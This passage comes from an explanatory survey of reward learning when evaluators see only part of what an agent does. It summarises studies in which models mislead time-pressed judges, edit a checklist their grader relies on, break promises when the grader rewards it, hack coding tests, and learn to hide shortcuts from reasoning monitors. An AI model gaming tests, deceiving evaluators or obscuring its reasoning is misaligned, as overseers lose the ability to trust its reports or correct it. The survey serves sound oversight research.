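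| NumPy, 50% | trust 0.9 | install quietly | stop | install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | trust 0.1 | install quietly | give the long report | install quietly |

The correction reached the best policy in three of the four settings, and standard training in none.

The NumPy task has no ambiguity because state rewards add up, although the same sum distorted the uncorrected fit. The evaluator can see whether an agent without Python stops or fails, and she values failing 1 lower. Failing after Python must therefore also be worth 1 less than stopping after Python. She can see failures after Python too, and their return of −1 means that stopping after Python is worth 0. With a trust of 0.9 she values silence at 4.5, so the quiet installation has a return x with 0.9x + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, which gives the true value of 5.

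The CUDA task does have ambiguity. With a suspicion of 0.5, the evaluator values a silent log at −2. The true returns of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure average to −2, but so do −2 and −2. Under the second pair, hiding errors looks better than showing them, by 4.5 to 3.5. Lang and colleagues point out another ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the trick, so a compatible return function can assign an arbitrarily high return to a success with the trick if it assigns correspondingly less to a success without it. Either ambiguity can lead a learner with a correct model of the evaluator to hide errors.

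The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck, though the odds were better than in the first row. At a suspicion of 0.9, silence has an average return of −4.4, and stopping has a weight of only a tenth in that average. From an even split, where stopping and a hidden failure both return −4.4, lowering the return of a hidden failure by 0.25 raises the return of stopping by 2.25, to −2.15. This is enough to make stopping the best policy if both kinds of success keep their return of 11. In the first row, the return of a hidden failure would have to drop by more than 2 from the even split before showing errors became the best policy.

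Using knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs can even produce a worse policy than standard training does. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to such policies. They suggest looking for learners that act conservatively when several return functions fit, but do not provide one.

### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

In these tests the fitting procedure used the evaluator's exact beliefs, which a real overseer would have to estimate. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes are tolerable if there is no ambiguity. Let δ be a bound on the size of the error in the assumed belief matrix. If δ is small enough, the inferred return function satisfies

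$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \delta\,\|G\|\,Q,$$

where the vertical bars measure the overall size of a list and Q depends only on the true belief matrix and on which returns are possible. This also limits how much the resulting policy can lose.

The factor Q can be large. Suppose, for the two-second hand, that the overseer assumes the evaluator is 60% sure about short contacts when she is really 50% sure. Solving the equations gives about 5.2 per second for grasping and −1.5 for hovering, so the hand still learns to grasp. Now suppose she is really 85% sure about short contacts and 90% sure about long ones, so her two ratings are 4.25 and 9. If the overseer assumes 95% for the short contacts, the error is again 10 percentage points, but the equations give 4 per second for grasping and 9 for hovering, and the hand learns to hover. The two videos give almost the same equation in this case, so a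 small error can make hovering score higher than grasping.

The belief matrix may also differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues mention ways to avoid specifying it, such as showing the evaluator some runs in full or letting the evaluator question the policy about what it did. Questioning the policy would require reliably reading a model's beliefs and translating them into human terms.

### Beliefs about features

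Lang and Forré apply the same correction to beliefs about features instead of whole trajectories. Let λ(τ) list how strongly each feature is present in trajectory τ, and let e(o) list how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present after observing o. If R lists how much she likes each feature, then

$$G(\tau) = \sum_k \lambda_k(\tau)\,R_k, \qquad \text{her value for } o = \sum_k e_k(o)\,R_k.$$

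The overseer uses the second equation to find R from her feedback and the first to compute the return. For simplicity, Lang and Forré mostly assume that she can state her values as numbers.

This version also covers evaluators who see everything but misunderstand some of it. In one of the paper's examples, a person judges code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She rates a valid program without noticing that it contains a vulnerability, so she believes its features are (0, 0, 0, 1) when they are actually (1, 0, 0, 1). If she never notices vulnerabilities, her dislike of them never affects her ratings, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits her feedback perfectly.

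If she also rates a program in which she notices the vulnerability, so that her belief about that program is (1, 0, 0, 1), then this rating minus her rating of the first program equals the weight she gives to vulnerabilities. The overseer can then penalise the vulnerability she overlooked, because the return uses the actual features. This works even if she never judges the first program correctly, as long as the overseer knows that she misjudged it.

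A model of the evaluator is *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. Lang and Forré prove that it is complete whenever every feature list that can actually occur is a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believes in for some observation. In particular, she must sometimes believe that each bad feature that can occur is present. She need not always be right, but the condition may still be hard to satisfy for faults that no person would recognise.

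### A model that is good enough

An overseer doesn't have a list of the evaluator's features either. Lang and Forré show that the overseer can use a different model if it *covers* the evaluator's, meaning that for any weights she gives her own features, some weights in the other model produce the same returns and the same feedback. If the covering model is also complete, any weights in it that reproduce her feedback give the true return function.

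The example has a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator views the grid from below, so she can't tell the upper row from the lower one, but she can see when the hand presses. The true return is the number of presses with the hand over the button, and the overseer knows in advance that only presses can earn a reward. The evaluator doesn't care whether the scene is rotated or reflected, so her features ignore these changes. The overseer can cover her model with an ordinary state-based model that requires equal rewards for rotated or reflected arrangements, and this covering model is complete.

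If the rewards need not be equal, the larger model still covers the evaluator's, but it is no longer complete, because rewards of 1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its top-to-bottom mirror image would cancel out in everything she sees. In general, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. A richer model is more likely to cover the evaluator's, but it needs more varied feedback or more prior knowledge to be complete.

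For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, such as a language model. Its internal activations would serve as the features:

1. Feed the model what the evaluator saw and record its activations.
2. Fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum predicts her feedback.
3. Feed the model full trajectories and use the same weights to compute returns for training.

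The proposal relies on research showing that many human concepts correspond to linear combinations of a model's activations. If the evaluator's features also correspond to such combinations, and the same combinations reproduce her beliefs, the model covers the evaluator's own model.

Reproducing the evaluator's beliefs is the most speculative part. If the only problem is that the video lacks information, and a capable model can infer no more from it than she can, the same model can serve in both steps. In the robot hand case, a model given the video would also represent a grasp, so the fitted weights would reward grasping. Given the actual positions, the model would then represent the hand as hovering and assign a low return. This is standard reward modelling, except that during fitting the reward model receives only what the evaluator saw.

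This no longer works if the model understands the observation better than the evaluator does. It would notice the vulnerability in the code while she approved of the program, and the weights would then reward vulnerabilities. Lang and Forré suggest prompting or fine-tuning the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. As evidence that this could work, they cite a model trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments, whose activations came to help predict human brain activity. But they also cite research that read the truth of a statement from a model's activations while its output was false, so a model that imitates an evaluator's mistakes may still represent the facts.

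Comparisons also leave a constant undetermined. This is harmless when the constant adds the same amount to every return, but here the weights that add a constant to every observation's value may add different amounts to different full trajectories, because the activations have no fixed total. The paper leaves this and the rest of the proposal to be tested by experiments, and reports none.

### When the learner has to estimate the state as well

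These corrections rely on a training program that can read the full trajectory. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that has only the observations and actions. At each step, the learner computes a belief about the hidden state, using the same kind of update that Choi and Kim's demonstrator used. The update needs a model of how states change and what observations they produce, which the learner has to estimate from data. Errors in this model cause errors in the beliefs, which distort the learned reward.

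The evaluator in this paper has correct beliefs, and her preferences follow the σ formula applied to the expected returns under those beliefs. The theory therefore covers cases where the feedback is sound but the learner misinterprets what it refers to. It doesn't apply to evaluators who mistake a hovering hand for a grasping one.

The reward is a weighted sum of d features, with unknown weights μ*. From N comparisons of runs lasting T steps, the learner obtains an estimate μ̃. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the bound is

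$$\|\tilde\mu-\mu^*\| \;\lesssim\; \frac{\sqrt d}{s\sqrt N} \;+\; \frac{T\,b\,\varepsilon}{s\sqrt\zeta} \;+\; r\sqrt\zeta .$$

The first term comes from having too few comparisons. The second comes from the learner's average belief error ε, where b limits the size of the features. The third comes from ζ, a number added to keep the error measure well behaved when the comparisons provide little information about some of the weights, and r limits the size of the weights. More comparisons shrink only the first term. Zolnouri and Cayci choose ζ roughly in proportion to ε, so the other two terms shrink with √ε, and halving them requires reducing the belief error to about a quarter. By their estimate, the first term falls to the level of the other two once N is on the order of 1/ε.

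Here s is the slope of σ at the largest return difference that the model allows. Where σ is nearly flat, preferences barely change with the returns, so they give little information about the returns. The slope falls exponentially with the length of the runs. With b = 0.1 and r = 1, 1/s is about 10 for runs of 10 steps and about 22,000 for runs of 50.

#### Errors that fade

A wrong model adds a new error to the belief at every step. The errors stay limited if the process forgets its past quickly enough. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. Both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The mixing condition is

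$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

If it holds, the expected belief error never exceeds 1/(1 − α) times the bound on the error added in one step. In the paper's four-state example, κ_P = 0.71 and κ_Φ = 0.32, so α is 0.88 and the expected error can build up to about eight times the one-step bound.

The condition is easier to meet when different states produce similar observations, so a sensor that distinguishes states better can weaken the guarantee. A learner with a wrong model may draw strong wrong conclusions from clear evidence. Slow change is a bigger problem, because if κ_P is 0, α is at least 1 with any sensor. A ball in a firm grip stays there and installed drivers stay installed, so the guarantee fails for many of the tasks where hidden states matter most. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict when states change almost deterministically.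 It is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may still work without it.

#### Three separate tests

All the experiments use synthetic data and test the parts of the argument one at a time. The first compares beliefs under a true model and a slightly wrong one, each with 20 states. Over 25 steps, the difference between the beliefs rose and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. It was larger for larger α and roughly proportional to the model's error.

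In the second test, the researchers estimated the model itself with a version of expectation-maximisation, the method from the patrol experiments. They used five models with 25 states that met the theory's conditions, and started from estimates near the true values. After 20 rounds with 80,000 simulated runs, the median error had fallen to about 42% of its starting value. A near-exact version of the calculation, without sampling error, reduced it to about 29%.

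The third test added belief errors of chosen sizes, between 0.05 and 0.30, to the features of simulated runs and used between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. The error in the learned reward fell as comparisons increased and was generally higher when the belief errors were larger. Part of that second pattern comes from the error measure, which can count the same mistake in the weights up to 2.7 times as much at a belief error of 0.30 as at 0.05. On an ordinary scale, the curves for different belief errors sometimes cross.

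The measured errors also stayed below the bound, but this is not evidence that the bound holds, because the errors could not have reached it. The estimates were limited in size, so the error could be at most about 4. With the paper's settings and a belief error of 0.05, the last two terms of the full bound add up to about 8, even with unlimited comparisons. The experiment supports the general direction of the result, but the result's numerical guarantees are too loose to be useful at this scale.

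### A hidden state in the evaluator

In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) model an evaluator with a hidden state. As Zolnouri and Cayci describe the model, the learner sees the state of the environment, but the feedback also depends on the evaluator's internal state. Lang and colleagues, whose own model gives the evaluator no such state, compare it to an emotional state that changes over time.

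An evaluator who has watched the robot hand drop the ball five times may be irritated and rate the sixth attempt lower than she would have if she had seen it first. Neither a better camera nor a belief matrix would correct this, because she already knows exactly what the hand did. To interpret her feedback, the learner has to estimate how her state changes from one video to the next.

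## Answers and programs judged by people with little time

Unlike the video of the robot hand, the screen in front of a person rating a language model often shows all the relevant facts, but the person has too little time to check them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training on approval under these conditions. They chose tasks with known right answers so they could compare what judges approved with what was correct.

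### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In the question-answering task, each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. Several readers without a time limit had determined which was right. The model, a small version of Llama 2, had to pick an option and argue for it.

Asking people for a verdict at every step of training would cost too much, so Wen and colleagues instead used a different reward model in each of two runs. The task-specific one imitated people's verdicts on answers with arguments. The general one imitated the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies.

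In the programming task, a small DeepSeek-Coder model wrote solutions to problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem. There were too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so the researchers first watched how people judge programs. Their judges mostly wrote simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The training reward was therefore 1 for a program that passed the two easiest benchmark tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two judges' verdicts and only 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

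The final judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. For each task, they judged the model's outputs on 250 questions, before and after training, without knowing which version had produced them. Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage next to it. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Each judge gave a confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Judges earned more for correct verdicts.

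### More approval without more correctness

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

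These figures can be roughly split into Lang and colleagues' two errors, which here are the shares of outputs that judges wrongly approved and wrongly rejected. The error rate is the sum of these shares, and approval minus correctness equals wrongful approvals minus wrongful rejections. If correctness did not change, wrongful approvals in programming rose by about 14 points and wrongful rejections did not change, which is almost pure deceptive inflation compared with the model before training. Under the same assumption, the general reward raised wrongful approvals by about 8 points and lowered wrongful rejections by about 1, while the task-specific reward raised them by about 11 and 5 points. Because judges in that last run also rejected more correct answers, approval rose by only 6 points while their error rate rose by almost 16.

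The judges also became more confident in some of their mistakes. In question answering, they accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence. In programming, the increase was mainly in wrong programs accepted with 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew that the problems were hard. Wen and colleagues advise caution about these confidence ratings, because their payments discouraged judges from answering "unsure".

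Carelessness doesn't explain the results. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% of judges with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming.

The judges' comments show how training changed the outputs. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one option and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions, more tangled logic, and fewer of the obvious mistakes that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

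Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had judges evaluate 160 of the questions. Correctness went up this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the judges accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after the main runs. On questions, the training did not reward good arguments, and the model's poor explanations left many judges unsure. On programs, the judges' confidence became a better guide to correctness. So the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, probably caused the misleading outputs.

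### What a time limit hides

The programming case closely resembles partial observation. The training reward depended on two tests, so a correct program and a wrong one that passed both received the same reward. No reward computed from those two results could have favoured the correct program over the wrong one.

The human judges wrote their own tests, which the model never saw in training, but its wrong programs could still pass all of them. One judge ran four tests, saw the program pass each one and declared it correct with full confidence, although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. A program with that pass rate would pass four randomly drawn benchmark tests about once in 200 tries (0.268⁴ ≈ 0.005). This example is hand-picked, but it suggests that people working under a time limit write easy tests and are especially likely to miss failures on difficult inputs.

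Unlike the door camera's view, the overseer's view of a program can improve with time alone. An hour with the program might well reveal the error, whereas an hour of footage would still not show the flowerbed. The judge also decides where to look, and the output influences her decision. When the code was tangled, the students gave up on following the logic and relied on their tests, which the model had learned to pass. An observation function can represent this if it depends on how the program is written. But correcting for it would require a model of the judge's attention as well as a model of her beliefs, like the one needed for the robot hand.

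A judge can also read all of an argument and still miss a fallacy in it, in which case a better education might help her as much as more time.

Even when the judge is a program, it can be hard to tell whether its mistakes come from seeing too little or from judging badly. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. The models saw the last five screenshots of each run. On runs of more than 16 steps, their accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failures they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. The paper attributes this to the missing screenshots. But in another test, which varied the number of screenshots from 1 to 16, no judge improved steadily as it saw more, so at least some of the mistakes must have another cause.

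### A reward model that never saw the story

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported serious problems with the question-answering runs. The program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before showing it to the model. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories and found that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story.

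A reward computed without the story can reflect how plausible an argument sounds but not whether the story supports it, and a model that hasn't read the story can offer little beyond plausibility. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to Llama 3.1, let the model reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it near 50%. With the new model but the story cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell while the reward rose.

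Wen and colleagues replied, according to the critique, that limited information was part of the design because human evaluation is limited in the same way. That defence has some force for the reward model. It is harder to see why the model being trained should not read the story it has to answer questions about, and the original paper mentions neither restriction. (If the comparison run on true correctness used the same shortened stories, the model could still learn something from them, since its accuracy improved.)

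Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges, so the measured error rates stand. People with the passage in front of them found the trained model's wrong answers more convincing. But the critique undermines the claim that ordinary training produces this effect. The programming run is better evidence for that claim, because the paper describes its two-test reward openly and the reward resembles what judges do. But that run cut off about a third of the problem statements and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code that is hard to read.

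Wen and colleagues had distinguished their work from experiments that deliberately lead a model into misbehaviour, citing as one example *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison and colleagues (2024), which trained a model on intentionally flawed rewards. A model in that study altered a checklist file that a synthetic evaluator relied on instead of inspecting the work, much as a busy person relies on a summary. Unlike a convincing argument, which affects how a judge reads a true record, the edit made the record itself false. More time would help this evaluator only if it spent that time checking the work rather than the list. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do this, but because the designers built the opportunity into the rewards, it provides little evidence of how often the behaviour would arise by itself.

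### Human judges and newer models

Wen and colleagues used small models that are now old. Several studies from 2026 had people judge the output of newer models, but didn't train the models on those verdicts. They therefore test only whether people's approval tracks the truth, not how training on that approval changes the models.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. In one condition, Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a single assigned answer, true or false, and the judge could ask it questions. This condition stood in for the feedback in ordinary RLHF. The conversation did not improve judges' accuracy, which was 51.25% before it and 48.75% after. When two copies of the model argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from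 41.3% to 57.6%, though part of the difference between the two results comes from the debate group starting well below chance. AI judges gained much less reliably from debate, and some got worse.

An opponent, whether a person or another model, can therefore save the judge some time, because it has an incentive to point out flaws in the answer. Explanations from the model that gave the answer are less useful. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several experiments in which AI explanations made users agree with the AI more often, whether or not its answer was right.

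People miss many errors even when they are looking for them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including mistaken ratings that the researchers had planted. The experts caught 44% of the planted mistakes and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Approval can also depend on qualities other than correctness that a judge notices at once. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested how often it stayed accurate when a user pushed back. It scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to flatter. About 400 people then each used one of these versions to discuss policy questions or revise emails. They rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the flattering version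 no better than the one without special instructions. A reward based on such ratings would therefore favour the other two versions over the most accurate one, but would not favour flattery over the model's usual manner.

### Feedback after the consequences

Some mistakes in an answer are hard to spot by reading it but obvious once somebody acts on it. A customer who buys the wrong television will notice when it arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for feedback at that point. Since waiting for real consequences is slow and may harm people, they simulate the consequences instead.

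Their main test is a shopping chatbot that has access to the prices and features of three products, which the customer has to ask about. The true utility is −1 if the customer buys a product that lacks a feature she needs, and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys a suitable product, the true utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying 1,000 when 800 would have been enough gives 0.8.

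Let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation and s the actual state of the world, including what the product can do. Liang and colleagues compare two values:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s,z)].$$

In the first, s comes from the customer's beliefs b, which the chatbot has just influenced. In the second, s comes from a simulator P that does not use the chatbot's claims. The customer's state of mind still appears in U because it determines what she buys.

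Suppose a customer needs an 8K screen, none of the televisions for sale has one, and a chatbot persuades her to be 90% sure that the cheapest does. A television is worth 1 to her if it has an 8K screen and −1 if it doesn't, so before delivery she values the purchase at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. An honest answer would lead to no purchase and a value of 0, so immediate feedback rewards the lie. With accurate hindsight, she would value the purchase at −1.

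The method stops the chatbot from increasing its reward by raising the customer's expectations, even when the simulator is wrong, but the simulator's errors can still lead training to reward a lie. If the simulator gives the television a 30% chance of having an 8K screen, the lie is worth −0.4, whatever the chatbot tells the customer. If it gives a 70% chance, the lie is worth 0.4 and training will reward it.

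Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with seven or eight billion parameters. A larger Llama model simulated the customers, supplied the outcomes and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero. Both rose when the simulated customers learned the outcome before giving feedback.

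They then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots, choosing what to ask and reading answers prepared in advance:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why the problem is easy to miss. People who judged on the spot could hardly tell the two chatbots apart.

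This form of hindsight is still a partial observation, because only buyers learned whether the product met their needs. A chatbot that wrongly talked a customer out of a good television would leave no evidence of its mistake. The task is also easy for the method, since a purchase has one clear result that arrives quickly. To expose a rare fault in a program, the simulator would have to produce the unusual input that triggers it, which is the kind of test the hurried students did not write.

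### What o3 believed about its grader

The definition of deceptive inflation does not distinguish between a model that picked up habits because they earned reward and one that has learned to work out what its grader wants. The two may behave differently once the grader changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart, similar to moving the patroller's dock into plain sight.

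The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour followed:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one option and the users or developers prefer the opposite. For example, the grader likes double quotation marks in code and users like single ones.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
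3. Give both copies ordinary tasks and measure how often each uses double quotation marks. The first copy's rate minus the second's shows how far the model sides with the grader.

The two parties must have opposing preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other wanted the same. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please its users.

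Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional EU law. Their behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to any instruction.

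They also tested whether a model would break a promise, which matters more than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The late version broke the promise in 87% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks. The early version broke it in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively.

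The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped breaking them once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

As a check, the researchers used models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in a version of Kimi K2.5. The o3 result still comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and more capable models might recognise the implanted beliefs.

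The graders in the documents were automatic, but the finding also matters for an overseer who relies on hurried people. Habits a model learned from judges who had three minutes might persist for a while after she gives them an hour. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader could instead improve as soon as it learns of the change, and get worse again as soon as it believes the judges are back to three minutes.

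## Language models whose written reasoning is graded or left ungraded

The students who judged programs in ten minutes saw only the programs. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the overseer can read that too and must decide whether the reward should depend on it. If she grades only the final output, the model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look good. If she grades both, she can discourage bad plans as well as bad results, but she also rewards the model for writing whatever reasoning she approves of.

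In December 2025, OpenAI researchers pointed out in *Monitoring Monitorability* that written reasoning is a partial observation of the agent, like a subset of its actions, because it doesn't represent the model's full computation. They use *monitorability* to mean how well a reader can use the reasoning to identify particular aspects of the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm, and they care more about this than about whether the reasoning is complete.

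Developers have reason to grade a model's reasoning because it has to follow the same rules as the answers if users can see it, and because shorter reasoning costs less to produce (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* describes a developer that trained its model's reasoning heavily against a reward model. The reward model gave higher scores for length, the model exploited this, and the developer had to keep recalibrating.

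### What a reader of the reasoning catches

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI watched one of the company's most advanced models as it trained on coding tasks. The model had to add a feature to a codebase, and it earned its reward if all the tests passed. It discovered two ways to make the tests pass without adding the feature, and both spread to nearly every task. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking.

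An older model, GPT-4o, served as the monitor. One copy received only the agent's actions and outputs, and another also received its reasoning. Both had instructions to look for any sign that the agent was dodging the task. The researchers could later find every use of the two shortcuts with a simple text search, so they knew what each monitor had missed:

| | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
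|---|---|---|
| First shortcut, share caught | 40% | 93% |
| Second shortcut, share caught | 80% | 97% |
| Both together, share caught | 60% | 95% |
| Share of alarms that matched one of the two | 81% | 77% |

The last row understates both monitors' precision, because alarms about a third kind of misbehaviour count as false alarms. The monitor did find other kinds, which worked only on particular tasks. The researchers' impression is that they came across few shortcuts in these coding tasks that it had not flagged, but nobody can count the shortcuts that both they and the monitor missed.

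In this run the reasoning had no effect on the reward. OpenAI used the alarms to find and fix faults in the tasks, and each shortcut largely disappeared after the corresponding fix.

### Penalising what the model writes

It seems natural to build a monitor this good into the reward, and Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model. They left the coding tasks open to one easy shortcut, which they could detect by restoring and rerunning the original tests. The monitor, again GPT-4o, now received only the reasoning.

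When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model took the shortcut increasingly often and its written reasoning showed this openly. Halfway through training, the monitor caught nearly every case. In the other run, the model was rewarded only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no alarm. Early in training, this model produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised one and took the shortcut no more often. Later, it still took the shortcut less often than the unpenalised model, but at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. The penalty was the same throughout, so the early and late results differ only in how much training had taken place under it.

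A small calculation shows how one penalty can first help and then fail. Suppose honest work passes the tests 40% of the time and the shortcut passes them 90% of the time. The monitor raises an alarm at 95% of reasoning that mentions the shortcut and, by mistake, at 5% of reasoning that doesn't. A successful run earns 1, and the average rewards are:

| | Output graded | Output and reasoning graded |
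|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.90 | 0.855 |

When only the output is graded, a shortcut earns the same reward whether or not the model mentions it in its reasoning, so training gives the model no incentive to hide anything or to be honest. When the reasoning is graded too, the shortcut earns the least reward if the model mentions it and the most if it doesn't. A model that has hardly ever taken the shortcut silently will first move toward honest work, which now earns far more than taking the shortcut openly. With enough further training, it will come across the silent shortcut, which earns even more.

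The result depends on how well the shortcut works when the model doesn't write about it. If the shortcut were hard to take without planning it in writing, so that a silent attempt passed the tests only 30% of the time, that attempt would earn 0.285, less than honest work. Baker and colleagues likewise suspect that complicated shortcuts are harder to take without explicit reasoning, but expect this difficulty to shrink as models improve. Their experiment used a very easy shortcut, which would have been much harder to hide from a monitor that also received the model's actions.

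Holmstrom's theorem, by which an informative signal improves a contract, does not by itself justify grading the reasoning, because a model writes its own reasoning and so controls the signal from the start. The bubble wrap on the packing bench was good evidence only because the courier had not put it there for his colleague to see. If he can freely leave some lying about, his colleague will see it as often when he packs carelessly as when he packs carefully, and the shop gains nothing by paying for it.

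Baker and colleagues also tried leaving the monitor out of the reward and using it afterwards to discard outputs. The model could make up to 32 attempts at each task, and the first one the monitor did not flag was accepted. From about a quarter of the way through training, shortcuts rapidly became more common among the penalised model's accepted attempts but stayed rare among the unpenalised model's. However, midway through training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the unpenalised model's attempts. The researchers conclude that developers may have to accept drawbacks like this one, which they call a monitorability tax, and avoid putting strong pressure on the reasoning.

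Repairing the tasks that a monitor flags is a much weaker pressure of the same kind. Shortcuts that the model mentions get repaired, while those it takes without mentioning them still earn reward. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this effect in their own runs but could not rule it out.

### A penalty in a Google training run

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage on the same problem from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It concerns a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty reached the model's reasoning. Google had not set the run up as an experiment but analysed it afterwards. Over the course of training:

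- terms to do with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, in relative terms;
- signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent, also in relative terms;
- the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. On that scale, the shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in far fewer words. An overseer who judged by how much the model wrote about shortcuts would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter.

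In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which can happen without any penalty on the reasoning, as in Baker and colleagues' first run. Google's case is also much milder than theirs, in which the monitor ended up catching almost nothing.

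### How a reward for the output shapes the reasoning

Given these results, an overseer might use a grader that receives only the output, not the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2026) shows that this protects the reasoning less than one would expect.

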